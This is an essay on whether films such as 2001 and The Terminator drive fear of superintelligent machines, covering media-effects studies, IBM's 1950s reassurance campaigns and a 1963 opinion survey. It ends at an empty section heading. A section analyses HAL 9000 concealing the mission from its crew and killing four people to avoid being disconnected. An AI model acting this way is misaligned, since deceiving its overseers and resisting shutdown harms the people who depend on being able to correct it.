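# Films, fear of superintelligent computers, and how the computer industry has answered it

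## How a film might change what people fear, and how to test it

The fear of superintelligent computers is the worry that people will build machines cleverer than themselves and be unable to overrule them. It goes back to the 1940s, when the first electronic computers appeared. The most familiar images of it came later, from films, above all HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and the killer machines of *The Terminator* (1984). The computer industry has responded to the fear in different ways, from IBM's campaigns of the 1950s to the public quarrels among AI executives in 2026.

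Many writers hold the films responsible for people's fear of intelligent machines. Stone (2025) wrote in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* that HAL "planted an idea in the public's imagination" that machines will one day become too intelligent for people to control. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, has wondered whether anyone would fear lethal autonomous machines if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018).

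The political scientist Charli Carpenter doubts Stone and Scharre's view that stories of robot uprisings make people worry about letting machines kill. She studies the campaign against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) pointed out that American film and television portray lethal robots in many different ways. She suspected that the uprising stories are so prominent in politics because people already worry about the ethics of letting machines kill.

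The popular claim contains three separate claims. The first is that films raise perceived AI risk, meaning how likely and how serious a person thinks harm from AI is. The second is that the fear lasts after people leave the cinema. People who make the claim usually also imply a third, that the fear changes what people buy, how they vote and which laws officials write. A film could frighten its audience for only an evening, or for decades without changing any law.

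### Which fear

A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The statistician I. J. Good described one in 1965 and called it an "ultraintelligent machine". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system that acts against their wishes. Either could happen without the other, since a superintelligence might do as its owners ask, and people might lose control of a much less capable system. Writers who fear the worst speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

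Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, told Stone that an AI would not have to be self-aware to pose an existential threat. But film computers tend to be conscious characters, which makes it easy to suppose that the danger comes from consciousness.

People also fear AI for reasons that have nothing to do with HAL. A bookkeeper may expect to lose her job to software, her neighbour may dislike cameras that recognise faces, and a third person may have lost a loan because of a faulty program. All of them can truthfully tell a pollster that AI worries them. So can Emily Bender, a computational linguist, who told Stone that she worries about privacy, the environmental impact of data centres and chatbots that encourage suicide, not about machines deciding to kill us all. On a single question about "concern over AI" she would count as worried, and a researcher might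 attribute her worry to Kubrick. Questions about killer robots don't isolate fear of superintelligence either, because an autonomous weapon doesn't need to be very intelligent.

### How a story could change a belief

The slowest route is cultivation, the hypothesis that long exposure to recurring media portrayals makes people think the real world resembles them. The method for testing it grew out of a project begun in 1967, and George Gerbner and four colleagues explain it in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Researchers first code a large sample of television programmes to find recurring patterns. They then ask viewers questions about the real world and look for the "television answer", the one that matches what television shows. Finally, they compare how often heavy and light viewers from the same demographic groups give that answer. The difference, called the cultivation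 differential, is their estimate of what television contributes.

This theory offers little support for blaming *2001* for the fear of computers. Gerbner and colleagues were describing the effect of television as a whole over many years, in a country where the typical household had a set on for about seven hours a day. They warned against crediting one genre with an effect, because people who watch a lot of one kind of programme mostly watch a lot of everything. They also called the question of whether the viewing or the outlook comes first misleading and irrelevant, but anyone who blames the film has to answer it. The recurring pattern is also not obvious in the case of AI. Alongside HAL, Stone lists the android Data of *Star Trek*, the lovably anxious C-3PO of *Star Wars* and Samantha, the assistant who falls in love with a human in *Her*. Someone would have to count such portrayals before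 claiming that screen computers are mostly menacing.

A single film could change what people fear through narrative transportation, the degree to which a story absorbs a person. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, took the metaphor from Richard Gerrig, who in 1993 compared a reader to a traveller who comes home somewhat changed. Roughly, they propose that the viewer's attention, feelings and mental images all converge on the story. Facts that contradict it become harder to recall, and stopping to argue would spoil the enjoyment. They also draw on Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they hear by default and disbelieve only with effort. An absorbed viewer doesn't make that effort, and so may leave believing some of the story's premises. Vivid scenes also resemble direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes,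 and viewers who are attached to a character give more weight to what the character believes and goes through.

Green and Brock tested this with written stories, chiefly a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who reported more absorption held more beliefs in line with the story, and it generally made no difference whether the researchers labelled the text fact or fiction. Knowing that a film is fiction may therefore protect people less than they suppose. In most of the experiments, though, the researchers only measured how absorbed each reader was, and readers who already thought the world dangerous may have been more absorbed by the story. The last experiment, with 258 readers, is more persuasive because the researchers reduced absorption by changing the reading instructions, and agreement with the story fell as well.

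There is less evidence that such changes last. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, report that most studies measure effects immediately or shortly after the story. One meta-analysis in their review found that stories changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour over time more than other kinds of message did, but it found no significant long-term effect on beliefs. Perceived AI risk is largely a belief about what will happen, so this finding counts against the idea that a film can raise it for long. The effect might last better in people who keep thinking about a story after it ends, inventing other endings or discussing it with fellow fans.

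A film might also change what people fear by giving them examples to remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argued that people judge how probable an event is by how easily examples come to mind. An essay with the same title, *Availability*, describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, whose subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. Subjects probably overestimated homicide because people talk more about murders. People can at least recall real murders, but nobody has lived through a machine takeover, so the examples that come to mind are fictional, such as scenes from films.

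Priming is the most fleeting of these effects. It means bringing an idea to mind, for example by naming a film, just before asking a question, to see whether the answer changes. Bryant and Zillmann include a chapter on media priming by David Roskos-Ewoldsen and two colleagues. A primed answer may not reflect a settled change of opinion, and two political scientists disagreed about what it does reflect. Michael Horowitz had found that public support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that the best guide to public opinion is what people say when nobody has primed them. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if an experimenter had begun by describing weapons that turned on their masters. Horowitz replied on the same blog (2016) that he was measuring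 how political framing changes opinion, which is different from measuring opinion in a vacuum. For the influence of films, it matters both how afraid people are when nobody mentions HAL and how much mentioning HAL changes that.

### Fiction as evidence

A film also gives people something to compare advanced AI to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such AI is dangerous, noticed that more than half the time, people first responded to the subject with some version of "you mean like the Terminator". According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined a name for the mistake of treating fiction as evidence in a 2003 talk. He argued against it in an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

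Yudkowsky argues that writers choose events because they entertain, so those events are not a sample of real ones. A novelist must also choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Readers of an ordinary story get one detailed sequence of events, and a short label such as "*The Matrix*" makes all those details feel like a single idea.

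A film can also lead people to consider a scenario without the evidence needed to single it out. In information theory, each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Yudkowsky treats "AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*" as a 100-bit proposition, one scenario among 2¹⁰⁰ (the figure is only illustrative). It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these to four, and only then would this one be worth considering. Someone who starts from the film skips that step and asks only whether the scenario will happen. He thinks people who do this seldom believe the film but still treat it as a historical case, as though the nuclear war in *The Terminator* had happened on another planet and might happen here.

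The comparison may not make people more afraid. Yudkowsky complains that *The Matrix* makes the subject feel like entertainment and suggests a long war between two sides. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct would not be much fun to watch. Someone who knows the subject only from films might expect a fight that the heroes win, or might find the topic faintly silly. In that case, films would lower perceived AI risk, which is the opposite of what is popularly claimed.

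*Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight. A perfect reasoner would not need insight, having already considered every hypothesis. People have limited time and imagination, so a story can show them a possibility that deserves some weight but that they had never considered. One commenter got the idea of an agent that pursues its goal with complete efficiency from *Terminator 2*, but added that a real one would have won as soon as it had a clear line of sight. Another objected that in a sane world, serious analysis would supply such ideas and nobody would need the film.

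The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky allows that a novelist's choices may be weak evidence, as the novelist's own forecast, and the reply accepts that a film proves nothing about the future. A fair way to test an argument that mentions a film is to remove the film and see whether the argument still holds. "AI will rebel, because HAL did" fails, because HAL is its only evidence. Bengio's claim that an unconscious machine could still be dangerous does not depend on HAL, so a speaker can fairly use HAL to illustrate it. The argument that machines must be safe because the fear of them came from films also fails. Experiments on film audiences can help show where a fear came from, but not whether it is justified.

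### What each kind of study can show

For a long time people said that science fiction influenced policy but didn't check whether it did. Kevin Young and Carpenter ran an experiment because, as they wrote in Good Authority, the supposed effect "has not really been tested". The table ranks the available kinds of evidence, from best to worst, by how well they can show whether films raise fear at all. The ranking is different for the other two claims.

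| Evidence | Films raise perceived AI risk | The fear lasts | It changes policy or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Strong | Only if researchers return to the same people | Small acts only, such as signing a petition |
| Before-and-after comparison | Fair, if non-viewers serve as a comparison | Fair, with repeated measurement | Fair, if someone kept records |
| Correlation between viewing and attitude | Weak | Weak | Weak |
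| Opinion poll | Gives the level of fear, not its cause | Gives the trend, if the wording stays fixed | Almost nothing |
| Officials' recollections | Almost nothing | Anecdotal | Often the only evidence there is |

When researchers choose at random who sees a film, the viewers and non-viewers differ at the outset only by chance. Without randomisation, people with certain views choose certain films, and this selection effect produces a correlation that looks like influence. A before-and-after comparison avoids some of this problem by following the same people, but elections, product launches and alarming news in the same months could also change their opinions. The order of the questions can also affect the answers. When Young and Carpenter asked their science fiction questions first, opposition to autonomous weapons rose only among the heaviest science fiction fans, according to remarks quoted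 in Bleeding Cool.

Recollections are more useful than their place in the table suggests. Researchers can't randomly assign presidents to watch a film, so a historian studying its effect on policy has to ask who saw it, when, and what they signed afterwards. Carpenter took a related approach in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, using interviews with leading campaigners and her own observation of campaign events. But people like to tell a good story about their own decisions, and a film that changed their mind makes a very good one, so a memo from the week of the decision is better evidence than an interview twenty years later.

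An ideal study would combine these methods. Some weeks before the screening, researchers would measure perceived AI risk inside a longer questionnaire that hides the study's purpose, with separate items for loss of control, job loss, surveillance and error. They would then randomly assign people to watch a full-length film in which a computer turns on its crew, an equally tense film with a human villain, or one with a friendly machine. The film with the human villain would help control for the possibility that a frightening evening makes people gloomier about everything. The researchers would repeat the questions the next day, after a month and after a year, each time reminding a random half of the participants of the film first. If only the reminded half showed more fear, the film would have left a memory that a reminder could trigger, but not a settled belief. To measure behaviour, the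 researchers could offer everyone the chance to write to a legislator or give money to a campaign.

Such a study would have to be large. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized* reports an average effect across 149 meta-analyses of .21, measured as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. By the usual formula, a study with two groups would need about 175 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It would need about 700 to detect an effect half as big, and more to add a third film or make up for people who drop out within the year.

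Even then, Scharre's question would remain unanswered. Most adult participants will already know HAL or the Terminator, if only from jokes, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more film on people who grew up with dozens. Young children, who have seen fewer such films, would make a better comparison group, although results from eight-year-olds would be hard to generalize to voters.

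## 1946 to 1964: IBM and the fear of "giant brains"

Most of the fears that people now trace to HAL were in print within a few years of 1946, well before *2001* came out in 1968. But readers already knew stories about dangerous machines. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), the mathematician Marcia Ascher found tales of machines turning on their makers as far back as Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In an Ambrose Bierce story from the 1890s, an automatic chess player strangles its inventor in a rage at being checkmated. In a 1926 story by another writer, a metal brain builds giants three hundred feet high to conquer the world. The fear therefore predates *2001*, but the early computer years can't show what people would have feared without any fiction.

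### Who called them brains

On 14 February 1946 reporters came to the University of Pennsylvania to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer that the US Army had paid for in secret during the war. As Martin recounts in *ENIAC* (1995), the mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button and the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second, before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have needed 30 seconds to reach its target. The next day's headlines included "Magic Brain" and "Army's New Wonder Brain", and a Philadelphia paper said the machine "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

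Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles that she found in the court papers of a lawsuit over the early computers. She argues that headlines like these shaped public opinion of computers for decades. They may have, but a count of headlines is only evidence of what people could have read. Blaming *2001* for the fear of computers because its computer is frightening has the same weakness.

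Several people who built computers objected at once. The War Department told reporters that ENIAC would not replace original human thinking, and John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, said much the same. When the London *Times* called ENIAC an electronic brain that November, the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the editor that the term was misleading. Alan Turing, who was designing a British computer, rejected the idea that it could completely replace a human brain. Yet that month a British government press release announced the design of Turing's machine as a "New Automatic Brain".

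Some of the people who built early computers had supplied the brain metaphor. In his 1945 plan for the modern computer, John von Neumann called its switching elements neurons and its components organs, as Thomas Haigh points out in *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early artificial intelligence. "Memory" comes from the same set of borrowings, though people no longer notice the metaphor. Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains, but Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published the first popular book on computers in 1949 under the title *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*.

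Berkeley meant less by "think" than his title suggests. Haigh explains that Berkeley counted a machine as thinking if it handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build such a machine at home from some relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper tape readers. But Berkeley also predicted that computers would soon match the human brain and eventually surpass it. In *Giant Brains* he described ENIAC as a prodigy who in 1946 "began to earn his own living by electronic thinking".

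Leary (1957) was still using the phrase "giant brains" in *Behind the Giant Brains*, where it appeared above a photograph of an ordinary IBM business machine in a magazine for radio and television enthusiasts. Scientists sometimes corrected the press's exaggerations, but they also made big claims themselves. *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, a study of articles in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, found the basic elements of the myth of thinking machines in pieces by leading researchers.

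### Two different worries

Most people who worried about computers in the 1950s seem to have worried about work. *Collier's* ran an article headed "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and *Fortune* predicted that "office robots" would eliminate the human element in offices. In 2000 the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons and clippings on the subject in IBM's archives. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes one cartoon from his research, in which a boss shouts at an employee that he isn't paid to think because the firm has an electronic brain for that. Yood suggests that the way companies prepared for computers also fed the fear. Before a company bought one, efficiency experts usually asked the staff to explain their jobs step by step, and when managers then promised that no one would be fired, the staff didn't believe them.

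The other worry was that machines would come to run human affairs. In 1950 *Time* put a Harvard computer on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Ascher quotes a local newspaper that tried to reassure readers uneasy about machines taking over the world that "one can always pull out the plug". She thought science fiction writers had largely moved on from that theme by 1962, partly because Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics had made the obedient robot popular, but that the public might still be uneasy.

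An answer to one of these worries may not address the other. Telling a payroll clerk that computers are stupid does little to ease a fear of losing the job, since payroll is the sort of work a stupid machine can do. A promise that no one will lose a job also doesn't address the fear that computers will be in charge.

### IBM's reassurance

IBM helped create the image of computers that it later tried to soften. According to Martin, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, insisted on housing the Mark I, a calculator that IBM had built for Harvard, in stainless steel with blinking lights so that it would look futuristic. In 1947, when IBM's engineers had just finished testing the Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator (SSEC), Watson told them to take it apart and reassemble it in the ground-floor lobby of the company's headquarters on Madison Avenue. The lobby was open to the public, and people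 on the pavement could watch the machine through large windows. IBM unveiled the SSEC on 27 January 1948 and kept it running there until July 1952.

Gil Press, in *How Steve Jobs and Thomas Watson Sr. Sold AI to the Public*, credits Watson with seeing that "giant brains" had to become palatable to ordinary people. Watson presented the machine as a way to extend human thought, not as a rival to it. The passage Press quotes from Watson's biographer, Kevin Maney, supports the narrower claim that Watson knew how to sell a computer. Maney describes reels of tape ticking like clocks and thousands of tiny lights flashing in no discernible pattern. The display made the computer familiar but no easier to understand. Passers-by affectionately nicknamed the machine "Poppy", but cartoonists spent years drawing computers as walls of lights and dials.

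An effort to calm the public about computers began in the early 1950s. In *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger describes this effort and quotes the rumour IBM wanted to dispel, that computers were about "to take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants". His main example is *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy with Katharine Hepburn and Spencer Tracy. IBM provided the equipment on the set, operators and training, and the film opens on a machine with the IBM logo.

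Tracy plays Richard Sumner, an efficiency expert who brings a computer called EMERAC into the reference library of a television network. Hepburn plays Bunny Watson, who runs the library and assumes he has come to replace her and her staff. Her fear seems justified when a second EMERAC, in the payroll department, sends them all dismissal notices. But the notices are a mistake, and the librarians keep their jobs. The machine also fires the head of the network and Sumner, who isn't on the payroll. The library's EMERAC malfunctions too, when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and is fixed with a hairpin.

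Ensmenger calls the film an unalloyed triumph for IBM because it portrays the computer as a useful but dim-witted servant. He quotes a reviewer who concluded that automation was "plainly no menace to Kate". One reviewer's opinion is weak evidence of what audiences felt, and Ensmenger himself doubts that office workers could have taken much comfort from the plot. The film mentions no one like Bunny Watson in the payroll department, where the other machine had gone. The joke about the notices is also less reassuring than it seems, because a computer has dismissed an entire company by mistake, and no harm follows only because people notice the error and ignore it.

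The following year IBM tried a gentler approach than that of *Desk Set*, which makes the computer look ridiculous. For the company's pavilion at the 1958 World's Fair in Brussels, the designers Charles and Ray Eames made *The Information Machine*, a ten-minute cartoon that presents the computer as the latest in a long line of tools people have invented to cope with information.

The business-machine industry also sent witnesses to Congress as part of its public relations campaign, which Yood says was meant to dispel the idea that the electronic brain destroyed jobs. The industry had some evidence for its position. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 20 companies that had installed large computers. Of the 2,800 employees affected, only nine, about 0.3%, had lost their jobs. Yood warns that this figure understates the computer's effect on employment, because some firms moved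 people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. The study also didn't address the fear that machines might one day control people.

### The "only does what it is told" argument

The best-known reassurance was that a computer can do only what its programmers tell it. It goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". An essay in The American Scholar points out that her words have two meanings. Salesmen had good reason to stress the first, that the machine can do only what people know how to order. The second is that it can do everything they know how to order, which may turn out to be a great deal.

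The argument was sound for most programs of the 1950s. A payroll program multiplied hours by rates and subtracted tax, and a clerk with the same rules could have worked out every figure by hand. Mauchly gave a simple version of the argument in 1946, when an algebra student wrote to ask about doing a problem on a computer. He replied that the machine could do only arithmetic, so somebody had to work out beforehand which arithmetic it should do.

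Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a harder case. Samuel worked at IBM and wanted a computer to learn the game. A full search was hopeless, since there are about 10⁴⁰ possible choices in a game, so the program looked a few moves ahead and then estimated how good each resulting position was. In simplified form, the estimate was a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measured some feature of the board, such as the balance of pieces or the freedom to move, and each w determined how much that feature counted. One learning routine stored positions the program had already encountered, with their scores. The other compared the current position's score with the score from looking ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. Samuel wrote the rules for changing the weights but didn't specify what the weights should be, which he didn't know himself. By 1964 the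 program consistently beat him.

Every step of the program still followed from its instructions and the games it had played. But having written it no longer enabled Samuel to predict its moves, and he was no longer the better player. People who used the slogan tended to conclude from the first fact that a programmer could still predict and outplay his program, and therefore that computers were harmless.

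That last step fails even for simple programs. One category in Ascher's survey covers stories in which computers cause trouble by following orders literally. In one, somebody leaves a seemingly minor detail out of a railway's scheduling program, which causes chaos. In another, the system that runs a city's routine tasks gets in the way when the population tries to return after a war.

Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, made a different argument against the idea in his essay "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", which many students read in a 1963 collection. He treated intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, along which both people and machines could be placed. On that view, judging a machine's intelligence requires asking how well it does each kind of task, not just pointing out that it follows a program. Samuel's program played checkers rather well.

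Samuel continued to make the argument. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article for *Fortune*, reports his case in detail. Samuel said the program won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, not through any technique that people couldn't know. He expected that programs would one day modify their own rules, and that machines would even design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show them how, which would require them to understand more than before, so people would stay on top.

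This claim is much stronger than the slogan, and the checkers program fits it poorly. Samuel understood learning in checkers well enough to program it, but the resulting program still played better than he did. It is not obvious why someone who understood how to make machines learn in general would be any better able to match the machines they built. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

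Burck added that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His own figures don't support this. Ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each would cost about $10 billion, a hundred million times less. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion. Samuel may still have been right that such a machine was far off, but because nobody in 1964 knew how to wire it up, not because of the price.

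Other researchers whom Burck quotes made bolder predictions. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by that in 1964. Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell argued that a large program, written by many people over a long period and able to modify itself, might eventually surprise even its makers, and that people would then have to call it creative or change what they meant by the word. Simon's chess prediction and Minsky's prediction were both too early, but *Fortune*'s readers could find serious scientists, and not just films, forecasting machines that would outthink them.

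Burck sorted the public's worries into three: mass unemployment, humiliating inferiority to cleverer machines, and the temptation to let computers make decisions that people should make. He traced the general dread to the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines. He dismissed the worry about unemployment and mostly sided with Samuel on inferiority. He took the temptation to hand over decisions more seriously, because it does not depend on the machine being clever.

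The psychologist Ulric Neisser described that danger best. He told Burck that a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing even in circumstances that nobody foresaw, but a computer can deal only with those that its programmer anticipated. Neisser shared the IBM salesmen's premise that a computer does only what it is told, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that people should be very careful about what they let it decide. Two other scientists, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, worried that military computers would react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge.

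Burck replied that businesses compete, so a company that surrendered its judgment to a machine would lose out to smarter rivals. That may hold where bad decisions cost money quickly, but it offers little reassurance about a military system, or about a machine whose decisions are profitable for the company and bad for everybody else. He also took the warnings themselves as a sign that people would heed them, which is optimistic. Even so, the claim that a computer "only does what it is told" remained popular for a long time. A piece in a Creative Computing (1977) collection was still attacking it as "the stupid computer myth".

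### Did IBM stop its AI research out of fear?

According to a popular story, IBM gave up artificial intelligence because the subject frightened its customers. The most dramatic version appeared in the trade press, in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O* (Rozek, 2014). IBM's Nathaniel Rochester had helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field under the name "artificial intelligence". In Rozek's telling, Rochester came back saying that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Rozek says that orders for the IBM 701 then stopped coming in, IBM announced it was suspending its research, and its salesmen told clients that computers could do only what people programmed them to do.

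Rozek gives no source, and the details don't fit. IBM had announced a successor to the 701 in 1954, so the Dartmouth workshop wouldn't be needed to explain a drop in orders after 1956. The twenty-year prediction closely matches one Simon published in the 1960s. IBM's reassurance had also started in the early 1950s, before the workshop.

Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979), for which she interviewed many of the researchers, is a better source. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article by Wu Yi-Chieh of National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes the relevant page. McCorduck writes that IBM's stockholders asked Thomas Watson Jr., who had succeeded his father, why the company was wasting money on playing games. Sales executives had a separate worry, that customers would find the machines so psychologically threatening that they would refuse to buy them. The executives therefore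 decided on a hard-sell campaign that pictured the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron".

Retellings tend to merge the stockholders with the sales executives. As McCorduck describes them, the stockholders thought checkers and chess were frivolous and were not alarmed by clever machines. The sales executives were afraid of what customers might feel, but that is not evidence that any customer cancelled an order. McCorduck's account is good evidence that IBM promoted the slogan on purpose, but weaker evidence that public fear ended the research.

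It is also doubtful that the research ended. Wu writes that IBM suspended its AI projects and that Samuel left to join competitors in Europe, but Burck's 1964 article describes Samuel as a consultant to IBM's director of research. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council writes more cautiously that IBM's interest cooled and that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, while work on checkers and chess continued. The council doesn't say why IBM's interest cooled. Its history relies mostly on published accounts and interviews, with little from company or personal records, so it can't rule out McCorduck's explanation.

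The evidence supports only the claim that IBM decided around 1960 not to back AI broadly, and that its sales side was playing down what computers could do at about the same time. Worry about frightening customers may have been one reason for the decision, alongside the cost and the complaints about games. The internal report would be the first source to check.

### What Americans thought in 1963

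The best evidence of what the public believed about computers before HAL is a national survey by Robert S. Lee. He published it in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970 as "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution", but Martin dates the survey itself to 1963, five years before *2001* came out.

Lee asked people how far they agreed with statements about computers, and found two separate sets of beliefs in the answers. One was that the computer is a beneficial tool for human purposes, and the other was that it is a more or less autonomous thinking machine that inspires awe and a sense of inferiority. Martin lists some of the statements behind the second view: that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can do, that they make people feel machines can be smarter than humans, and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening".

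Lee found that the two views were independent, so knowing how useful someone thought computers were told him almost nothing about whether that person found them unnerving. If, to use invented figures, 80% of people thought computers were helpful and 50% found them awesome and a little frightening, independence would mean that 40% held both views. A pollster who asked only whether people were for or against computers would miss this overlap.

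The independence of the two beliefs also suggests a problem with some of IBM's reassurance. A company can persuade people that its machines forecast the weather and get the payroll out on time without easing their worry about machines that seem to think. *Desk Set* and the "quick moron" campaign were at least aimed at the second belief, but there is no comparable survey from 1950 to show whether they weakened it. Lee's results show that after a decade of such efforts, the idea of the computer as an awesome thinking machine was still a recognisable part of public opinion.

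The survey is only an approximate measure of the fear of superintelligence. Someone who was delighted by computers could agree that they stagger the imagination. The statements Martin lists also mix what a computer can do with how it makes people feel, and none is about whether people might lose control of one. They are closer to Burck's second fear, of inferiority, than to perceived AI risk.

Lee's survey is useful for judging the influence of *2001* because it was done before the film came out in 1968. Americans already connected computers with thinking, superiority and fright, so the film can't have introduced those ideas to the public. It could still have strengthened them, or added the idea of a computer that kills to protect its mission. To find out, a researcher would need at least to repeat Lee's questions after the film's release.

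## 1964 to 1975: HAL 9000, IBM and the first surveys after the film

Stanley Kubrick first wrote to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in March 1964. They worked on the script of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and on Clarke's novel of the same name at the same time. The film opened in Washington on 2 April 1968, and the novel came out a few months later. Their plots are nearly the same, but only the novel explains why the ship's computer kills people.

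### What HAL does, and why

HAL 9000 steers the spaceship *Discovery* to Jupiter, watches over three hibernating astronauts and plays chess with Frank Poole, who loses. Poole and Dave Bowman are the only astronauts awake. HAL reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The two men bring the part in and find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if the part turns out to work, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

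When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL uses Poole's pod to kill him. While Bowman is out retrieving the body, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleepers and then refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory modules one by one, while HAL pleads with him and finally sings "Daisy Bell". Bowman then learns from a recorded message that an alien object on the Moon has sent a signal towards Jupiter, and that the ship's mission is to follow it. HAL knew this all along, but nobody had told Bowman or Poole.

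The novel connects the secret with the killings, which the film never does. The planners have ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the two men, although HAL's makers built it to report the truth. Abrams (2017), in *What was HAL?*, a study based on Kubrick's archive, quotes Clarke's remark that HAL "had been living a lie". The strain leads HAL to make mistakes, which lead the astronauts to consider disconnecting it. HAL has never slept, so it takes disconnection for death, and it has orders to carry on alone in an emergency. After the film's release, Kubrick gave a different explanation, telling an interviewer that HAL had an emotional crisis because it couldn't accept evidence that it was fallible.

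If Kubrick's explanation is right, HAL kills out of something like wounded pride, and a computer without emotions would be safe. In Clarke's explanation, HAL means no harm but becomes dangerous because the people giving it orders didn't notice that the orders conflicted. The fault lies in what people told it, as with the over-literal computers in Ascher's survey.

Six years before the film, Clarke, one of HAL's two creators, ridiculed the idea of hostile machines. Infostory's *2001* (2018) quotes his *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in which he called it "so absurd that it is hardly worth wasting energy to refute it". He blamed comic strips and lower-quality science fiction for spreading the idea, and argued that more intelligent beings are more cooperative. His novel doesn't quite contradict this, because its HAL isn't malicious, but people who saw only the film had no way of knowing that.

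### How HAL differed from earlier film computers

Audiences had seen dangerous computers before HAL. In *The Invisible Boy* (1957) a computer plots to take over the world, and in Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965) a computer with a harsh, croaking voice rules a city. Both are villains the hero has to defeat, whereas HAL starts out as a colleague. One of the astronauts tells a television interviewer that he thinks of HAL as another person, and HAL says that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. The crew have given HAL control of their air, course and doors because it has earned their trust, so they are in danger as soon as it fails.

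According to Abrams, Kubrick first recorded the American actor Martin Balsam as HAL's voice but found him too emotional, and replaced him with Douglas Rain, a Canadian. HAL sounds just as polite when it refuses to open the doors as when it discusses Bowman's sketches. The three sleepers also die quietly, without a struggle, while a display reads "Life functions terminated".

HAL also looked nothing like the machine in IBM's lobby. In 1965 Con Pederson, who worked for an effects company that Kubrick had consulted, sent Kubrick a telegram about the design. He predicted that computers would shrink to "little featureless magic boxes" within a decade or so, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *The Design of HAL 9000*. In the film the crew mostly see a red lens on a panel. The lens never moves or changes expression, so viewers can judge what HAL is thinking only from what it says.

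Kubrick nearly made a more reassuring film. The Register's *2001* (2018) describes an early script in the archive in which a second, friendly HAL tells Bowman that he is right to disconnect the first. That scene could have led the audience to conclude that one machine had broken down and another had helped to put things right. All that remains of the idea in the finished film is the computer on Earth that notices HAL's mistake.

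HAL is a better example of loss of control than of superintelligence. For a while nobody on the ship can correct it or switch it off, and it kills to stop them from doing so. But it doesn't foresee that Bowman might come in through an airlock without his helmet, which a machine far cleverer than people presumably would. Bowman eventually shuts HAL down, as Ascher's newspaper had promised people could, but only after it has killed four people.

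### IBM's work on the film

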